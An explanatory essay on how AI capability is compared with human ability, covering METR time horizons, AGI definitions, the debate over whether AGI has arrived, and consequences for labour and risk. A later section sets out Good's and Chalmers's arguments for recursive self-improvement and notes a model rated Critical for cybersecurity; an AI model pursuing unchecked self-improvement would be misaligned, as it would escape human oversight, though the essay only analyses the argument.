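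METR's estimates change when it changes its tasks. METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on a larger set of tasks, and most of the new figures fell within the old margins of error. The range for Opus 4.6 is wide, from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks METR had. To estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks the model fails as well as tasks it solves. When METR added Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

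### What the hours compare

According to METR, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a 12-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model can work alone for 12 hours. The tasks are also nearly all about software, machine learning or cybersecurity, so a model with that horizon can't necessarily do everything a person can do in 12 hours. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other areas, such as self-driving and using a computer, and found similar exponential growth but very different horizons. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude.

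The scale also has no point that marks human level. A task's length is the time people take to finish it, so every task on the scale is one that some person could do. A horizon of 12 hours means the model has an even chance of completing a task that takes a person 12 hours. Neither that horizon nor one of 12 days would place the model above or below a person.

A four-hour task isn't necessarily twice as difficult as a two-hour one, even though minutes form a ratio scale. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Among tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder for AI. Raising an AI system's time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours,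 although both are tenfold increases.

Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. The horizon measures task length, so whether ability also grew exponentially, or sped up when the doubling time shortened, depends on how much more ability each doubling takes.

A task's difficulty depends on more than its length. METR's earlier estimate of GPT-5's time horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

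Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that the human sample is small and biased and that the tasks are unrealistic. The first objection matters more for the horizons than for their growth rate. If METR's professionals took twice as long as typical experts on every task, every horizon would be twice too long, but the doubling time would be the same. The bias would distort the doubling time only if it differed between short and long tasks. That is possible, since fewer people are willing to spend a whole day on a task.

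Witkin's second objection is stronger. METR's tasks differ from a lot of real work because a computer can score them automatically, few of them punish mistakes, and none involves other people or agents. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues, partly from OpenAI data, that horizons on real research tasks are far shorter. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 its agents succeeded on 46% of internal research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and on 35% of those that would take four to eight. That would put the 50% horizon at around two or three hours, well short of the 12 hours that METR had estimated for Opus 4.6 eight months earlier.

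Some of this gap is probably due to differences in whose time is measured. METR times people who are new to a task, such as a freelancer who has never seen the code. If OpenAI's estimates are for its own researchers, who know the code well, a job they would finish in three hours might take a newcomer a day or more. The kind of task also matters. In the same data, agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code for running finished models.

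METR has since added tasks that are harder to score, and it published its update in November as *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models are weaker at judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI, its staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. We would expect this if hours of programming measure little besides programming ability.

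### When the time limit decides who leads

The time horizon compares how long people take with how often machines succeed. A more direct comparison is to give people and machines the same problem and the same amount of time. Hjalmar Wijk and colleagues at METR did this in 2024 with RE-Bench, a set of seven machine learning research problems, such as making a program run faster without changing what it does. They collected 71 eight-hour attempts by 61 human experts.

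When each side had two hours in total, the best AI agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were slightly ahead. With 32 hours, which both sides could divide among several attempts, the experts scored twice as high as the best agents. The agents tried things quickly but gained little from extra time, while the experts started slowly and kept improving. So in 2024, whether experts or AI agents were better at these problems depended on the time limit.

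The models of 2024 are long out of date. In OpenAI's data, agents' success rate rose between March and October 2026 from 23% to 46% on two-to-four-hour tasks and from 13% to 35% on four-to-eight-hour tasks. The agents still do worse on longer tasks, which fits the pattern in RE-Bench. But OpenAI didn't have its researchers and agents attempt the same tasks under the same time limit, so the figures don't show how many hours people now need to overtake the agents, or whether they still would.

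If the number of hours at which people overtake machines keeps rising, machines will catch up on short jobs long before long ones. An agent may already be better than a company's engineers at building a quick prototype, but may not be better at building a system that the company will maintain for ten years.

### Above the best human

Norm-referenced scales stop at the best human, so a system that barely beats everyone in the sample ranks no lower than one that beats them by a wide margin. Burnell and colleagues suggest the 99th percentile on every faculty as a very high standard, but warn that no practical sample is likely to include the full range of human ability. In a sample of 1,000 people, only ten are in the top 1%. The best score in the sample would be a stricter standard, but they point out that the uncertainty of a maximum is hard to estimate. The maximum also tends to rise as the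 tester recruits more people.

Using the whole world population raises the limit without removing it. The rarest ability anyone alive can have belongs to one person in about eight billion. By the formula −log_B(p), that is level 9.9 with a base of 10, about 6.6 with the fitted base for volume, and about 14 with the one for knowledge. If nobody alive can answer a question, p is zero and the level is infinite. A problem slightly too hard for the best mathematician would therefore have the same level as one that would take a thousand years of mathematics. Long before that point, no data support the estimates, because no test can measure what one person in a billion can do.

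Criterion-referenced scales can extend beyond human performance. A high-jump bar at three metres is a clear standard, although the world record is 2.45 metres. The ADeLe levels have no fixed maximum, so someone could write descriptions for levels 6 and 7, and difficulty measured in bits has no human limit either. But when nobody succeeds at a level, researchers can no longer use the share of people who succeed to check whether two dimensions are equally hard there. They would have to extend the fitted lines and assume that they stay straight.

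The time horizon is somewhere in between. It can go well beyond 16 hours if METR finds people to do longer tasks, but timing professionals on work that takes months would be slow and expensive. For some tasks, METR already uses experts' estimates because it has no reliable times. A task that no person could finish in a lifetime has no human time to measure. A team's total hours are a poor substitute, because METR's tasks are meant to be hard to divide among people. If a machine solved a problem that people had tried and failed to solve, that success would not raise its time horizon.

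Testers can also compare machines with each other, as they do in chess. Magnus Carlsen's rating peaked at 2882, the highest any person has reached, and lists of chess programs rate the best ones above 3500. The programs' ratings come from games against each other. A program rated 100 points above another should score about 64% against it, but a person would lose to both.

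## What would count as having caught up

People roughly agree about when machines caught up with humans at chess, because winning games is an agreed measure of skill. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and about ten years later even the best players could no longer expect to beat the best programs. Intelligence in general has no such agreed measure, so the catch-up point, when an AI system first counts as having reached human intelligence, depends on the rule someone chooses.

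### Six proposed rules

Turing's rule, that judges can't tell the machine from a person in a typed conversation, is the oldest and the easiest to check. Johnson, writing for the University of California, reports that judges in a March 2025 study took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, much more often than they did the actual humans. The test must therefore measure the impression a machine makes on the judges rather than how close it is to people, since a machine can't be closer to people than people are. That impression depends on how long the judges have to question it. The conversations in that study lasted five minutes, while Kurzweil's bet on the Turing test, made in 2002 with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor, gives each judge two hours with each candidate.

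In the Google DeepMind paper "Levels of AGI" (2023), Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues reject the Turing test as a definition of AGI because language models already pass some versions of it. They instead propose five levels, each with a minimum standard for most cognitive tasks.

| Level | Minimum performance |
|---|---|
| Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person |
| Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults |
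| Expert | 90th percentile of skilled adults |
| Exceptional | 99th percentile of skilled adults |
| Superhuman | better than every person |

"Levels of AGI" describes its Competent level as the closest to what most people have meant by AGI. It rated ChatGPT in September 2023 as only Emerging, because the chatbot was competent at short essays and simple code but not at most other tasks.

The percentiles compare a system only with adults who have the relevant skill, so that people who can't read English, for example, don't lower the standard for writing it. This makes the Competent level harder to reach than it sounds, because a system would have to be about as good as a typical chemist, a typical translator and a typical tax lawyer, and nobody is all three. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a later Google DeepMind paper, adopts the Competent level as its definition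 of AGI but describes it as roughly the intelligence of a single median person, which is a much lower standard.

To verify that a system is Competent, a tester would need a list of tasks and a pass mark, but Morris and colleagues provide neither. They expect the pass mark to be a very high percentage, though probably not 100%, and want testers to keep adding new tasks. *Defining AI Agents*, a 2026 survey, reports that Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel criticize the levels for treating a system as either narrow or general, with nothing in between, and propose five levels of generality instead.

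When a system scores close to a pass mark, whether it passes depends on the exact choice of tasks. Suppose a system must succeed on 90% of tasks to count as AGI, and it manages 90.5%. If testers replace 1% of the tasks, chosen at random, with ones the system can't do, its score falls to about 89.6% and it no longer qualifies. Majumdar (2026) argues from results like this in *The Relativity of AGI* that a claim of AGI is undefined unless it specifies the tasks, how often each comes up, the measure of success and the resources allowed. Those are sensible requirements, but the exact choice of tasks matters less for a system well past the mark. If the system managed 99%, testers would have to replace about 9% of the tasks to bring it down to 90%.

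Chollet suggested in December 2024 that AGI will have arrived when nobody can come up with tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. This rule needs no pass mark. One such task is enough to show that a system hasn't caught up, but failing to find one can't prove that it has. The best possible evidence would be that many people with an incentive to find such tasks had looked and failed. The rule also ignores everything that ordinary people find hard, so a machine with the abilities of an average adult would satisfy it without being able to do a chemist's job.

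OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". To test whether machines meet this definition, someone could list occupations, weight them by total pay and compare machines with workers in each. The result would depend on whether the list included physical work, which the charter leaves open. Morris and colleagues place this definition at their Exceptional level, and object that some abilities we associate with intelligence have no clear economic value.

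The charter's rule also changes as the economy does. Most American workers farmed in 1800. Machines have since taken over most of that work, and people have moved into other jobs. When machines make a kind of work cheap, it becomes a smaller part of the economy, so "most economically valuable work" tends to mean the work that still needs people. A rule that used a fixed list of jobs from a particular year would avoid this.

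The remaining two rules set much higher standards. Bostrom's graph includes a level at which one AI system is as capable as all of humanity combined. *Superintelligence 6* notes that he placed this after the "crossover", the point at which the AI itself does most of the work of improving it. Genewein and colleagues give a more concrete standard for artificial superintelligence (ASI). The system must at least reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem, and it must finish much sooner, perhaps ten times as fast. This test would be too expensive to run often. A tester could instead ask a system to redo ten years of work by an existing research field, but the system would probably have read the results already.

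Genewein and colleagues also consider a standard they call "human obsolescence", which a system meets if it performs as well alone as with a large group of people. This is easier to test in a single field, by giving the same problems to the system alone and to the system with human partners. In chess, machines beat the best player years before human partners stopped being useful. In 2005, eight years after Deep Blue's victory, two amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online tournament that included grandmasters and a specialised chess machine. Today a person would struggle to improve on the best programs' moves.

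They decided against this definition partly because it sets a higher standard than their own, and partly because they thought it could mislead people. Even if people could add nothing to a system's thinking, they would still have to use the system to produce things they find worthwhile.

### Better tools raise the human level

Every rule that refers to human performance sets a target that rises over time, because people become more capable as their tools improve. Genewein and colleagues note that, in the extreme case, people could match a superintelligence at any task by building one and asking it to do the task. To exclude this, they allow their imaginary experts only the technology of 2010. Bostrom similarly fixed his human baseline at 2014.

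Morris and colleagues suggest it may be better to let people use the tools they would have in practice. For example, they would decide whether a self-driving car is safe enough by comparing it with a driver who has modern driver-assistance technology, since the car would replace that driver.

This makes sense for cars, but it is strange when one of the tools is the AI system being compared. Someone who can use the system can always give its answer as their own, so the system can do better than they do only if they make its answers worse. Otherwise it can at most tie with them, which happens when the person no longer adds anything, so the comparison tests whether people have become obsolete.

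### Four dates for one system

The invented system that took the same three tests each year for four years shows how much the choice of rule matters. The person it is compared with scores 50 on each test, in reasoning, knowledge and learning.

| Rule | First year in which the system passes |
|---|---|
| It beats the person on at least one ability | 1 |
| It beats the person on the plain average | 2 |
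| It beats the person on the geometric mean | 3 |
| It beats the person on every ability | 4 |

Four journalists with different rules for when the machine has caught up could announce it in four different years and all be right. More testing wouldn't resolve their disagreement, because they already agree on every score.

A pocket calculator can satisfy the rule that requires a lead on only one ability, so hardly anyone would accept that rule as a definition of human-level intelligence. The other rules are easier to defend. The choice between the two averages depends on whether, in the work being done, strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another.

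Humans would become obsolete in year 4 at the earliest. In year 3, the system scores 90, 99 and 45, so a team that leaves the learning to the person does better than the system alone. By year 4, the system is better than the person at all three, but the person might still improve the team's results by catching some of the system's mistakes, as the amateur chess players probably did.

### A zone instead of a point

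Even if we set these formulas aside, there may be no moment when the person and the system are equally intelligent. Suppose the system scores 70, 95 and 15 in year 2, and you can't say which of the two is more intelligent overall. If they were exactly equal, a system that scored one point higher on each test would have to be more intelligent than the person. But one extra point on each test doesn't seem enough to settle the question, so the person and the original system can't have been exactly equal.

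Philosophers call this the small-improvement argument. Chang uses it to support her view that two things can be on a par without being equal. She adds a second argument to show that such things are still comparable. We can imagine a system that scores 5 on every test and is clearly less intelligent than the person, then improve it one point at a time until it has the scores from year 2. Chang would say that a single point can't make a comparable pair incomparable, so the year 2 system must be comparable with the person too.

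Critics reply that her second argument resembles the ancient paradox of the heap. Removing one grain of sand never seems to turn a heap into something else, but if you keep removing grains, eventually there is no heap. The philosopher John Broome thinks the hard cases need no extra relation, because it is merely vague which of the two things is ahead. On either view, machines go through a period when they are neither clearly behind people nor clearly ahead of them, so the disagreement matters less for dating when machines catch up.

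How long the zone lasts depends on how much people disagree about the weights. Suppose every reasonable person gives learning between 25% and 60% of the weight and divides the rest equally between the other two abilities. If the invented system's scores rise steadily between tests, it overtakes the person on at least one of these weightings about two months after the test in year 1, and on all of them about four months after the test in year 2. For more than a year in between, reasonable people disagree about which is ahead. These dates are too exact, because nobody can say exactly which weights are reasonable.

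It can make sense to say that machines are approaching a boundary even if the boundary is vague. Someone driving from Lyon to Chamonix can't name the kilometre at which the Alps begin, but they can tell that the mountains are getting closer, and they have no doubt once they arrive. The same is true of the invented system, because it improves at almost everything each year. If it got better at mathematics but worse at learning, people could also disagree about whether it was getting closer.

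A machine could also pass through the zone without resembling a person. The philosopher Susan Schneider has suggested that AI may go from "savant" systems, which are brilliant at some things and very poor at others, to superhuman ones without a human-like stage in between. This happens in the example, where the reasoning score is already above 90 and the knowledge score is 99 when the learning score reaches 50. Genewein and colleagues similarly expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks. Anyone waiting for a machine with a human mix of strengths and weaknesses might therefore not notice that machines had caught up until they were far ahead.

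### The argument that AI is already there

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment published in *Nature* in February 2026, the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues, including Belkin, argue that AI has already reached the human level. They start from a common informal definition of general intelligence, the ability to do "almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do". They look for breadth (abilities in many domains) and depth (strong performance within each). They don't require perfection or mastery of every subject, because no individual person has either.

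They compare the evidence for machines with the evidence we accept for people, and divide it into three tiers:

- The Turing-test tier requires basic literacy and adequate conversation.
- The expert tier requires gold-medal performance at olympiads, PhD-level problem-solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
- The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs.

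According to Johnson, they conclude that the best language models meet the first two, while few people meet the third. *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, an article on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, quotes their reason for relying on behaviour, which is that we don't look inside other people's heads to check that they understand, so we shouldn't demand this of machines. They also accept that there is "no 'bright line' test" for general intelligence and that any exact threshold is arbitrary, but say that we can still recognise clear cases.

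This is a good argument that machines have general intelligence in the sense that individual people do. But that is a weaker claim than the comment's title suggests. Two systems can both be generally intelligent while one is far more capable, just as two people can both be tall but differ in height. *Turing cycles* (2026), a reply to the comment, criticizes it for slipping from general intelligence to AGI, which many writers define as matching people at most tasks. A reader could accept all of Chen and colleagues' evidence and still think that machines have not yet caught up.

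### Disagreements about the rule

Some objections to the *Nature* comment are about what general intelligence requires. Critics say that language models don't set their own goals. Chen and colleagues agree, but compare the models to the Oracle of Delphi, which only had to answer questions to count as intelligent. Will Conner, commenting at Daily Nous, found this argument too hasty because he thinks it plausible that a generally intelligent system must be able to form new goals in new situations and pursue them. Both sides may be right about how the models behave, but they disagree about whether general intelligence includes choosing what to do.

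Chen and colleagues make a similar argument about bodies. They say we would call an alien intelligent even if it could only talk to us by radio, and that physical disability didn't reduce Stephen Hawking's intelligence. Daniel Story, another commenter, points out that their definition refers to tasks humans can do. If controlling one's movements is a cognitive task, the alien might be intelligent without meeting that definition. Chen and colleagues could answer that the definition says "almost all", or that movement isn't cognitive, but either answer makes their original rule more specific.

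Chen and colleagues are less convincing about learning. Critics object that models need far more examples than children do. Chen and colleagues reply that a chess master who took ten years to learn is as good a player as one who took a year. The two are equally good at chess, but the faster learner would probably do better if both took up a new game. If efficient learning is one of the abilities we are measuring, as it is in Chollet's definition, then a system that learns slowly has less of that ability, even if it plays chess well.

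The philosopher Tim Maudlin rejects judging intelligence by behaviour. He argues that a large enough table listing a reply to every possible input could produce the right answers without being intelligent. He accepts that nobody could build such a table, but this doesn't affect his point that behaviour alone can't define intelligence. His argument seems right if intelligence depends on how the answers are produced, but not if it means performance on tasks.

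In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus also objects to relying on behaviour. The essay is a longer version of a reply in *Nature* that he wrote with Walter Quattrociocchi and Valerio Capraro. They cite pigeons that learned to pick out photographs containing people, even among photographs they hadn't seen before. This doesn't show that the pigeons could reason flexibly about anything else, but a researcher could find out whether they could by giving them other tasks. The example therefore supports testing more kinds of behaviour, but it gives little reason to think that behaviour can't settle the question.

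Marcus and his co-authors also accuse Chen and colleagues of changing the meaning of AGI. They say the term originally referred to robust, flexible competence in unfamiliar situations, and that economic definitions came later. But a definition from 1997 already included practical work. According to Morris and colleagues, Mark Gubrud used the term that year in an article on military technology for systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed, and that are usable in almost any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need human intelligence. An old definition isn't necessarily the right one, but Marcus and his co-authors are right that anyone who claims AGI has been reached should say which definition they are using.

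In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) go further and call AGI a flawed concept, partly because they doubt that people are truly general. Chen and colleagues assume that people have general intelligence. Whether they do matters for defining general intelligence but not for deciding whether machines have caught up with people, and the same is true of the choice of humans over apes as the standard.

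### Disagreements about the facts

Other parts of the dispute are about how well current systems work. Marcus and his co-authors say that high benchmark scores can come from training on similar questions, and that models often fail when a problem changes slightly. They cite medical studies in which models still answered correctly after researchers removed key information, but became unreliable after small changes to the questions. A model that diagnoses correctly without the necessary information is probably relying on something other than medical reasoning. Researchers can test each new model for such weaknesses, and Chen and colleagues would have a weaker case if these weaknesses proved common.

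Another study compared how people and language models judged the reliability of news sources. The two groups often reached the same final ratings, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models gave confident answers. This is a difference in behaviour, which the researchers found by looking at confidence as well as ratings, although Marcus and his co-authors present it as a difference hidden behind similar behaviour.

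This finding also bears on Chen and colleagues' reply about hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as true), which is that people have false memories and cognitive biases too. A commenter at Daily Nous responded that a philosophy professor can usually tell you which topics they know less well, whereas a language model's errors are unpredictable. If so, a fair comparison requires measuring both how often people and models are wrong and how well they can tell when they are likely to be wrong, an ability that Morris and colleagues want a test of AGI to include.

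Marcus and his co-authors also say that current systems lack persistent goals, struggle with long tasks and need people to set up and check their work. The claim about long tasks was already going out of date, given METR's estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The claim about supervision is harder to dismiss, because METR chooses tasks that a computer can score.

Their economic evidence is weaker still. They cite the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years, and evidence that only a minority of firms have gained much from using AI. These figures depend on prices, regulation and how quickly firms change their methods, as well as on what the systems can do. For this reason, Morris and colleagues argue that AGI should be defined by what a system could do, whether or not anyone has put it to use. The economic figures are direct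 evidence if the rule is about use, but only a rough indication if it is about ability.

The mathematical evidence has changed since the dispute began. Marcus and his co-authors discounted AI solutions to problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, partly because some of those problems had remained open through neglect rather than difficulty. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. That problem is one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million-dollar prize, so neglect can't explain why it had remained open. AGI Society cautioned that month that the proof still needed independent scrutiny. If the proof holds up, it would be a strong candidate for Chen and colleagues' superhuman tier, though only in mathematics.

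### Astra and the "AGI era"

People have announced the arrival of AGI several times, usually by different criteria. *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, a 2023 Noema essay by Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, said that AI had already achieved generality, the key property. It predicted that people would come to see the systems of that time as the first real examples of AGI, much as we now regard ENIAC, completed in 1945, as the first general-purpose electronic computer. Morris and colleagues agreed that those systems were fairly general but classed them as Emerging AGI because they thought the systems weren't good enough at most tasks. The disagreement was mainly about whether breadth alone was enough for AGI.

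Earlier in 2026, Nvidia's Jensen Huang had also said that AGI was here. R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* reports that he meant an AI agent that could create an app worth a billion dollars, even if the app soon faded. He put the chance of 100,000 such agents building a company like Nvidia at zero, so by his definition a machine could count as AGI without being able to do what he and his colleagues had done.

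OpenAI's Greg Brockman said at around the same time that he was "70 to 80% there". He expected AGI to be "jagged", or uneven in its abilities, but able to do almost any intellectual task that people do on a computer. The percentage suggests a scale with a known start and end, which Brockman didn't describe. Someone could check the figure against a list of tasks if he meant the share of computer tasks that AI could already do, but it would be much harder to check if he meant the share of the necessary research that OpenAI had finished.

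At the launch of GPT-6 Astra in September, Brockman welcomed people to "the AGI era". Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, reads this as a historical claim, like saying that the first smartphone began the smartphone era, even though it couldn't do most of what phones do now. On that reading, no benchmark result could confirm or refute the claim yet. Bauschard thought that Astra might begin such an era, but that it hadn't yet been shown to outperform people at most economically valuable work, which OpenAI's own charter requires of AGI.

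Brockman also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing", according to The Hornet's *Special Edition*, a business newsletter. The newsletter distinguishes four meanings of AGI: reasoning well, acting effectively in the world, having inner experience, and behaving socially and morally. In its view, AI has already achieved the first but has a long way to go on the second. People who use "AGI" in different senses could agree with all these judgements and still disagree about whether it has arrived.

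The AGI Society assessed Astra against a long list of proposed tests, and says that none is generally accepted. The evidence is uneven. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems, but only 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. The Society relies on results from earlier GPT models for the Turing test. ARC Prize, which produced some of the strongest evidence for Astra, warns that a near-perfect score on its games isn't proof of AGI.

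One of the tests on the list has an explicit pass mark. Marcus and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage chose ten very different tasks and agreed that success on at least eight would be strong evidence of general intelligence. They committed to this standard before seeing Astra's results, though that doesn't make their tasks the right ones.

AGI Society also points out that the Navier–Stokes proof came from an internal OpenAI model more capable than Astra, and that Astra only helped to formalise and check it, so the proof doesn't count as something Astra can do by itself. This matters for any test of catching up that compares AI with a single person. If the test counts the best result from any AI system on each task, the fair comparison is with the best person at each task, a standard no individual could meet either.

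## Which conclusions depend on a single scale

People argue about whether AI has caught up with humans partly because of what they think would follow. Some expect machines to start improving themselves at an explosive rate, or employers to stop needing people. Others conclude that AI would be dangerous, or that we would owe it moral consideration. Some of these conclusions may depend on an overall ranking of people and machines, while others may depend only on a fact about one ability.

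### The intelligence explosion

Good's argument has four steps:

1. People will build an ultraintelligent machine, one that far surpasses anyone at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So this machine can design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines can design better ones still, and so on, until human intelligence is far behind.

Good expected ultraintelligent machines to design all the later ones, on principles he did not try to guess.

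The third step uses only one of the machine's many advantages, its skill at designing machines. The best designer of machines would do just as well at this step even if it couldn't write a sonnet. In the fourth step, "better" has to mean better at designing machines. If the first machine designs a second that writes better sonnets but is worse at design, the chain stops there.

The philosopher David Chalmers sets out the argument more strictly in *The Singularity* (2010). He starts by assuming that some measure gives every system an intelligence value. He calls a machine AI+ if it is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI++ if it is at least as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. To get from AI+ to AI++, he needs a "proportionality thesis", which says that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent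 systems.

How far intelligence can grow depends on this thesis. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than its designer, intelligence grows a hundredfold in 49 generations. But if the gains halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, intelligence never rises more than about 21% above its starting point.

These percentages make sense only on a ratio scale, and nobody has one for intelligence. Chalmers admits that any measure on which the argument works can almost certainly be rescaled, perhaps by taking its logarithm, into one on which it fails. He therefore restricts the argument to measures that match our intuitive sense of intelligence. This isn't enough, because most people have no firm intuition about whether one person is 10% more intelligent than another.

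He then shows how to do without a measure of intelligence. His second version uses two capacities, G and H. G is a capacity that amplifies itself, such as programming ability, and H is one that we care about, such as some kind of scientific reasoning. The argument needs two premises:

- People can create a system with more G than they have. From then on, if one system has more G than another by some ratio, the best system it can create also has more G by at least that ratio.
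- For any level of H, however high, some level of G guarantees it.

Suppose we build a machine with 10% more programming ability than we have. By the first premise, the best machine it can build will have at least 10% more programming ability than the best machine we can build, and the same reasoning applies to each machine after that. G therefore grows without limit unless something prevents the machines from using their abilities, and by the second premise H grows too.

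An ordinal scale is enough for H, because Chalmers's second premise concerns only whether levels are higher or lower. G still needs a ratio scale, so his argument still requires a unit, but a unit is much easier to find for a single capacity. For example, a developer could measure how much less computing a new training method needs to reach a fixed result.

Designing AI also takes several skills. OpenAI's agents, for example, were much better at monitoring training runs than at writing code to run finished models. A designer is as good as the systems it produces, so each skill should be weighed by how much it improves those systems, just as a baseball player's skills are weighed by how much they help win games.

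The second premise is about whether abilities go together. Chalmers thinks we care about an intelligence explosion mainly because of particular capacities, such as doing science, making weapons, bringing about peace or being happy. He finds it more plausible that scientific ability would improve with design ability (G) than that happiness would. But he points out that G need only go along with the ability to create systems that have the capacity we care about (H), so an unhappy designer could still make happy machines. The correlations also need to hold only within one type of system, not across every possible mind.

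Models' benchmark scores tend to rise together, but this supports the premise only if one underlying ability causes it. If developers have improved each ability separately, a machine that improved only its own programming might get no better at judgement.

Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* raises a different objection, which is that the growth assumptions behind an intelligence explosion have too little support, even with the arguments Chalmers and Bostrom give. This objection applies to both of Chalmers's versions, because diminishing returns could slow growth in programming ability as easily as growth in general intelligence. Chalmers regards diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious obstacle of its kind, but thinks an explosion is more likely to fail because people or machines decide not to continue.

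Even without a single scale of intelligence, Good's argument gives some reason to expect that machines' ability to design AI could grow very quickly. It doesn't show that machines would far surpass people at everything else. That claim needs separate evidence for each ability.

### The replacement of human labour

Economists who study automation rarely ask how intelligent a machine is overall. *What will remain for people to do* describes two ways they have divided work between machines and people. The first is by the kind of task. In an influential 2003 paper, David Autor and colleagues argued that machines could do routine tasks, which people can explain how to do, but not tasks that rely on knowledge people struggle to put into words. The second is by the ability a task requires, as in the popular claim that machines struggle with work that needs social intelligence. Language models have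 made the first division less reliable because they can learn from examples that nobody has explained.

Whether a machine replaces a worker depends first on how many of the job's tasks it can do. Automatic lifts replaced lift operators without being intelligent, because they could do nearly everything the job required. A machine that is better than people at most things may still not replace a plumber if it can't reach the pipes under a sink.

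People may still be useful for some tasks in a job even if a machine is better at all of them. Suppose an insurance office answers routine letters and settles disputed claims. In an hour, an AI system can answer 20 letters or settle 6 disputes, while a person can answer 2 letters or settle 3. The office has one hour of the AI system's time and one hour of the person's.

| How they divide the hour | Letters answered | Disputes settled |
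|---|---|---|
| Both spend half the hour on each kind of work | 11 | 4.5 |
| The person settles disputes; the AI spends 15 minutes on disputes and 45 on letters | 15 | 4.5 |

The second arrangement gets four more letters answered, although the AI is better at both tasks. Handling one dispute takes the AI longer than answering three letters, but takes the person less time than answering one. Economists say the person has a comparative advantage in disputes, an idea David Ricardo used in 1817 to explain why countries trade.

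This gives the person something useful to do as long as AI time is scarce, but it doesn't guarantee a decent wage. If the office can buy as much AI time as it wants, it will compare costs. At $18 an hour, the person settles a dispute for $6. If AI time costs $40 an hour, the AI settles one for $6.67, so the person keeps that work. If the price falls to $20 an hour, the AI settles a dispute for $3.33, and the person would have to accept $10 an hour to match it. Any score calculated from the AI's abilities would be the same at both prices.

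In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) argue that people became powerful through tools, not raw intelligence, so the debate about machines replacing people should not centre on intelligence. A farmer in 3000 BC had much the same brain as a modern engineer, who can move far more earth with a digger. In a passage that Wladawsky-Berger quotes, they propose to replace the concept of intelligence with capability and power, and reject the idea that "superintelligent" AI would make human labour superfluous. They expect people and organisations to keep most of the control over AI, and controlling it to become a growing part of people's jobs.

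People could have power over more capable machines, just as a company's directors have power over engineers who are much better at engineering than they are. But supervising AI is also a task, and another AI system might do it more cheaply. A job that exists because the law requires a person to sign off the work could disappear if the law changed. So the argument shows that a very capable machine need not make people superfluous, but it doesn't show that most people will keep their jobs.

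They also expect changes to take time. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a talk based on the essay, Narayanan separates the invention of a method from the products built with it, the early adoption of those products, and the later period when people adapt to them. A language model is an invention and an AI code editor is a product. Tests of the model don't show whether the product is useful. A rise in a capability index is therefore poor evidence that a particular group of workers are about to lose their jobs.

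*AI is not normal technology*, a reply on LessWrong, suggests that the essay is popular mainly because people want it to be true. That may be right, but the essay could still be true. It would count more against the essay if firms handed whole jobs to AI models soon after the models learned to do them.

### Danger

AI developers would treat a system as dangerous even if it didn't match people overall. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, sets separate thresholds for each capability. The 2025 version covered biological and chemical risks, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself, each with a High level and a more severe Critical level. The self-improvement category is close to Chalmers's G.

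On 1 September 2026, OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, as *Path to Astra* explains. It had first treated a model as High in that category only in February. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities.

OpenAI didn't need to weigh Astra's hacking against its other abilities to make this decision. Averaging them could have hidden the danger. Hacking is not one of the ten domains in Hendrycks and colleagues' definition of AGI, and a weak result such as Astra's on AutomationBench would lower an average without making the systems Astra could break into much safer.

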